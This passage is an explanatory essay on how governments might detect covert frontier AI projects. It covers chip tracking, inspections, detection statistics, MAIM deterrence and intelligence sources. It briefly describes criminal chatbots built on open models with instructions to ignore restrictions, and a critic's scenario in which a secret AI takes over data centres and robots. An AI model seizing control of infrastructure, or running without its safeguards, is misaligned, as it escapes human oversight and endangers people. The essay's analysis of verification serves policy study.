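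Distillation also makes other indicators less reliable, because a developer that copies another model's capabilities may have a stronger model than its chip purchases and research papers suggest. If the accusations are true, the best early sign of such a project may be in the commercial provider's records, which the provider has no duty to share with foreign observers.

### Groups that rent computers or adapt open models

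A small group has no data center campus to photograph and may never buy chips. It can use a commercial AI service, rent computers to train its own model, or download and modify an open-weight model, and each option leaves different evidence.

A company that runs a commercial service can see what groups do with it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The company found the operation, banned the accounts and passed technical details to the authorities. Such reports are reliable evidence that misuse happens, but they rarely include the number of innocent customers flagged by the same filters. Security researchers who test their clients' defences, for example, ask many of the same questions as criminals.

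A provider that rents out computers sees less, because the customer runs its own software. It sees only a name, a payment and a pattern of use. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could reveal rentals of AI chips by people already under suspicion. It would be much less useful for finding unknown groups, since thousands of start-ups and university teams rent a few dozen chips for a month and then stop.

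When someone runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own machine, no provider monitors its use. The documented cases came to light because the developers wanted customers. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported on WormGPT, a chatbot sold on criminal forums to write fraudulent emails and malware, whose seller said he had built it on the open model GPT-J. The journalist Brian Krebs identified the man behind it within weeks, partly from accounts he had used elsewhere. The advertisements for such products could have suggested that criminals were training their own AI, but in 2025 researchers at Cato Networks found that two later products under the same name were versions of existing models, Grok and Mixtral, with instructions to ignore the usual restrictions.

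These sellers were easy to find because they advertised, so their cases tell us little about how easy it is to find groups that keep a model for their own use. An AI group with aims like Aum Shinrikyo's would need to make fewer unusual purchases than the cult did. A server with eight H100s costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot for a sect but an ordinary expense for a small business.

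A covert project would still need people with rare skills, and anyone it tries to recruit might report it. Scher proposes sting operations in which investigators pose as a covert project to catch researchers willing to join one, or as customers to catch chip owners willing to rent to one. Police already use stings against drug dealers and terrorists. But someone who accepts a generous offer from an undercover officer might never have joined a real project, so counting successful stings would overstate the number of real projects. Infiltrators and former members can give better information about what a group is doing. If the group already has the skills it needs and doesn't sell or publish anything, they may be investigators' only source.

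## Would a covert AI project be caught, and what should follow an alarm

Nobody has publicly exposed a covert frontier AI project, so estimates of the chance of catching one have to come from models. The most detailed model is "Covert AI Projects", a supplement to *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, the small group of forecasters that published both, recommends such a deal. Since each government would expect the other to cheat, the supplement examines how far a cheating government could get.

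### How much China could hide

Under the deal, both governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. The governments would also trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that the other side's inspectors could monitor. If China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments are competent, the supplement estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent (an 80 per cent range) of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

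The scenario's world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which makes that range 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's median estimate was 1.5 million at one point, nearly as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. In the branch where China cheats, the figure is about 500,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, uses a round figure of 1.5 per cent, slightly above the top of the range.

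The estimate still applies if the US is suspicious, as long as the evidence is ambiguous. For example, by the time the deal began, analysts might have noticed a missing shipment and an unexplained substation, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

It also assumes that the United States gets much better at tracing chips. The low end of Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled by the end of 2025 was 290,000 H100e, about 1.4 per cent of the world's stock, and the median estimate was over 3 per cent. Controlling the factories would help a great deal with tracing new chips, but less with chips that disappeared before the deal. In this scenario, one of the two governments that control the factories is also the one breaking the deal.

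### Why a hidden project would be slow

According to a reply from the Plan A side, posted under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Thomas Larsen, 2026) gives the team's best guess that, with a tenth of the computing power for research, the final stretch to superintelligence would take six times as long (80 per cent range 3.5 to 8). The slowdown is smaller than the cut in computing power because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of experiments, and because the covert project keeps the models it has already trained.

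A simple formula fits the central figure:

slowdown = (cut in computing)^0.78

For a 30-fold cut, it gives a slowdown of about 14 times. In the scenario, the world would have reached superintelligence in 2030 without the deal, so about a year of work remained when the deal began. A covert project would take about 14 years to do that work, finishing around 2043. Extending Larsen's range for the tenfold cut in the same way gives 6 to 22 years.

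The reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project would reach "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. TED-AI means AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The reply gives a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal itself would collapse or badly weaken by then.

A project that is still progressing slowly and undetected in 2040 counts as a failure, so the 10 per cent success rate does not imply a 90 per cent chance of catching the project. If, for illustration, only 30 per cent of such projects would be fast enough without interference, observers would have to stop two-thirds of those to bring the success rate down to 10 per cent, and they might never notice many of the slow ones.

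The estimate of hidden computing power covers only what China could divert before the deal starts, and the authors treat later detection separately. They expect lie detectors and new ways of monitoring AI computations to make both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. They think observers would very likely find a project of this size even without those inventions, but they are less sure. Their confidence in lie detectors is hard to share on present evidence, because many innocent people fail a polygraph for every spy who is caught.

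Members of Larsen's team had different intuitions about covert projects, and he thinks further work could improve the analysis significantly. He doesn't know how to put a good upper limit on what a project could gain by distilling other developers' models. The scenario also assumes that the parties can eventually agree on whether anyone could steal a trained model's parameters. A thief who got them would skip much of the slow work that the team's model relies on. Most of the uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown exists because nobody knows precisely how fast AI software is improving now.

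### If algorithms improve faster

A covert project can copy a published idea much more easily than it can obtain another million chips. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public so that governments could see what was coming, but a covert project could read it too. *AI 2040* therefore proposes that progress under the deal come mostly from adding chips, and that regulators hold back new algorithms.

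The effect of outside ideas can be large. Start with the project that needs 14 years at its initial pace, and suppose that borrowed algorithms make its pace grow at a continuous rate r per year. The time it needs is then:

time = ln(1 + 14r) / r

On the other hand, one commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* said that AI chips probably break after about five years of use, and that a covert project may be unable to buy more. That lifespan is a guess, and chips may last longer. The last column below assumes that chips fail at a steady rate with an average life of five years and that the project cannot replace them.

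| Effect of borrowed algorithms | Time needed if chips last | Time needed if chips wear out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | Never finishes |
| Pace doubles every five years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Pace doubles every two years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Pace doubles every year | 3½ years | 4 years |

The doubling times are invented, and the paper's 10 per cent figure comes from a fuller model than this one. The table does show that the assumption to worry about is how quickly outside ideas arrive. Worn-out chips could ruin the project if those ideas arrive slowly, but if they arrive quickly, it finishes before many of its chips fail.

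A faster project also gives observers less time to find it. If they had a 15 per cent chance of finding it each year, they would have a 90 per cent chance over 14 years, 56 per cent over five and 43 per cent over three and a half. In the extreme case, Astral Codex Ten argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university department's hardware, a deal that assumes everyone will cheat becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

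One of the main open questions is therefore whether regulators could hold back algorithmic progress. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset while its model got subtly smarter. By the time an overworked American agency raised the matter, European and American companies would have copied the method. He doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. According to another participant, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because publishing everything would not discourage research enough.

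The same critic preferred to dismantle the chip industry, because factories are easier to police than ideas. He thought espionage would uncover a covert project more than 70 per cent of the time, and that other countries would then bomb it. Someone on the authors' side replied that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world full of chips, but could put its owner ahead if everyone else has given up theirs. The critic answered that a secret AI would be more dangerous in the world full of chips, because it could take control of existing data centres and robots. I don't think either reply is obviously wrong, and the author himself said it could go either way.

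### Several ways to be caught

Baker and colleagues argue for using several kinds of detection at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them and a flaw in one would not ruin an agreement. They identify six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips, either taps on network cables or sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

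Taps and sensors work only where inspectors can install them, which rules out an undeclared data centre. Inspectors therefore have fewer independent approaches for the sites that are hardest to find. Security features inside a chip, such as one that stops it working without a periodic licence, could still help, but only if the chip was made with them.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden sites. Every advanced chip starts in one of a handful of factories, where inspectors can count it before anyone can hide it. A search for sites has to cover a whole country, and the developer chooses where to build and how to disguise the building. A missing chip also gives inspectors a specific discrepancy to investigate. Tracking works less well for chips sold before it begins, so observers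 would still need some way to look for sites.

Suppose observers have three methods, chip records, thermal imagery and informants, and each has a 50 per cent chance of revealing a given covert project. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5 per cent

Suppose that half of all developers are careless and half are careful, and that each detection method catches 90 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones, or 50 per cent overall. Three such methods together catch almost every careless developer but only 27 per cent of the careful ones, or about 64 per cent of the total. The methods tend to miss the same developers, because one who buys chips through front companies is also likely to bury the building and vet the staff. Even ten such methods would catch only 65 per cent of the careful developers. If the methods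 failed independently across all developers, ten would catch 99.9 per cent.

More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites, independently of the others, the result depends on how many flags it takes to raise an alarm:

| Flags needed | Covert projects caught | False alarms per 1,000 innocent sites |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 88% | 143 |
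| At least two | 50% | 7 |
| All three | 13% | About 0.1 |

These figures assume independent methods and a single search. If observers repeated the search every year for ten years and errors were independent from year to year, nearly four in five innocent sites would be flagged at least once. An agency that never deleted flags would end up with a suspicious history for most innocent sites. Requiring two flags in the same year would reduce the share to 7 per cent, but would miss more real projects in any one year.

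If one site in a thousand contains a covert project, a site with two or more flags has only about a 6 per cent chance of containing one, which warrants a closer look rather than an attack.

### Threatening sabotage

How reliable detection has to be depends partly on what happens to a developer who gets caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows Aumann and Lindell's model, from cryptography, of a cheat who wants to stay hidden. The cheat holds back if the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the punishment exceeds the expected gain. A 70 per cent chance of detection may deter nobody if the punishment is a diplomatic protest, while a 20 per cent chance could be enough if the country would lose its data centres.

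A country may also have more to gain from a covert project than its chance of victory suggests. *AI 2040* puts that chance below 10 per cent and concludes that a covert project would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might want the deal mainly because it slows the United States, and could run a covert project on the side. The deal would then be worth signing even if the project failed, and only the penalty for being caught would deter China from starting one.

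In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a severe penalty, which they called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). They argued that a race for superintelligence threatens every state, since the leader might lose control of its AI, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A state that fears either outcome can sabotage the leading project, first by covertly interfering with its training runs and, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They compared this situation to nuclear deterrence and thought the world was already approaching it.

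Critics of MAIM doubt that rivals can see enough to know when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* uses the comparison with nuclear weapons to criticise a related part of the *AI 2040* plan, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips but would lose their own by doing so. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar stations in places such as Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect a launch, and each side knows that the other can. The essay likens the AI case to one in which the only sign of a launch is a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing. It adds that a government might use the threat for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on AI and would suffer less.

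Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected espionage to supply much of the missing information, because AI companies had weak security and their researchers talked to one another. Supporters of deterrence also point out that a threat can work without a precise trigger, since a government that doesn't know where the line is has a reason to stay well away from it. Both replies are fairly convincing for a well-known company in San Francisco, but much less so for a covert project, whose managers will have planned against spies and may believe nobody is watching. A threat to bomb visible data centres also gives a government a reason to build hidden ones.

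The *AI 2040* side answered the essay differently, saying it had chosen not to design a detailed procedure for settling disputes and inviting critics to suggest something better. It thought that making research public and leaving governments to "muddle through" would still improve on the present situation. Openness would give rivals a clearer view of declared laboratories, but they would also need a way to respond to a guarded building that someone claims is a weather centre, and that response should do little harm if the claim is true.

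### Inspection on suspicion

An inspection is justified at a much lower probability of a covert project than an air strike is. The United States and North Korea showed at Kumchang-ri that even bitter opponents can sometimes agree on one. An agreement could also set in advance how many suspicious sites each side may visit.

When American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban nuclear tests, they disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. It had once asked for about 20 visits a year but had come down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He thought an American negotiator had already indicated that this would be enough, which the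 negotiator denied, and he suspected that the inspectors would be spies. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them without inspections, but still allowed tests underground.

Inspectors' chance of finding a covert site depends on the quality of the list they choose from as well as the number of visits. The screening system described earlier flagged about 100 innocent sites and 4 covert ones. If inspectors picked seven of those 104 at random, they would have a 25 per cent chance of visiting at least one covert site. If a second check reduced the list to 5 innocent sites and 3 covert ones, three random visits would give them an 82 per cent chance. Better evidence before the visits could therefore be worth more than securing seven visits rather than three.

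For AI, inspectors would also have to arrive before the developer could wipe its computers and move its chips. They could seal the exits while both sides negotiated access, and ask for electricity bills, which are hard to change at short notice.

A government's refusal of an inspection is evidence that it has something to hide, but perhaps weak evidence. If 90 per cent of governments with something to hide would refuse, and 45 per cent of innocent ones would do the same to protect military secrets, a refusal only doubles the odds that a government is hiding something. If governments could cover unrelated equipment before inspectors saw the computers, innocent ones would have less reason to refuse, and a refusal would be stronger evidence.

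A right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Accusing another government is risky, especially if the inspectors find nothing, and the accuser may have to explain what made it suspicious.

### Evidence that a government will not show

A government may know that a covert project exists and still say nothing, because showing the evidence would reveal its source. If only five people attended a meeting, quoting from the minutes endangers the informant among them. If the government publishes an intercepted message, the developer learns which channel to stop using. The government then loses sight of the project just when it most needs to know how the developer will react.

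AI may make governments less willing to expose a good informant to support a single accusation. Mulligan expects human sources to become more valuable, and warns that counterintelligence services could adapt crime-prediction software to guess where foreign officers will meet their agents. That could make recruiting a replacement harder and more dangerous.

A government can sometimes protect a secret source by obtaining the same evidence another way. In January 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain had intercepted it on a cable that carried American diplomatic traffic, which it could hardly admit to the Americans. So it obtained another copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City and used that to hide the interception. Similarly, if an informant revealed the location of an AI site, analysts could have a commercial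 satellite photograph it and then publish the image. This would protect the informant, but the image would not show what the machines were for.

Governments can also give inspectors a location without explaining how they found it. The developer may still work out the source if very few people knew about the site. Asking to visit several sites, most of them decoys, would make that harder. A government that is allowed only two or three visits a year can't spare any for decoys, which is another reason the number of inspections matters.

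Outsiders should not take an intelligence agency's silence as evidence that it has found nothing, since it would probably also stay silent to protect a source. They should also give little weight to a minister who announces that secret evidence proves a rival is building a dangerous AI. Ministers made similar claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories, and a government misled by its informant sounds as sincere as one whose informant is telling the truth. Allies can judge such claims better if a few cleared specialists from each country are allowed to read the original reports and learn who the source is and which other reports came from the same person.
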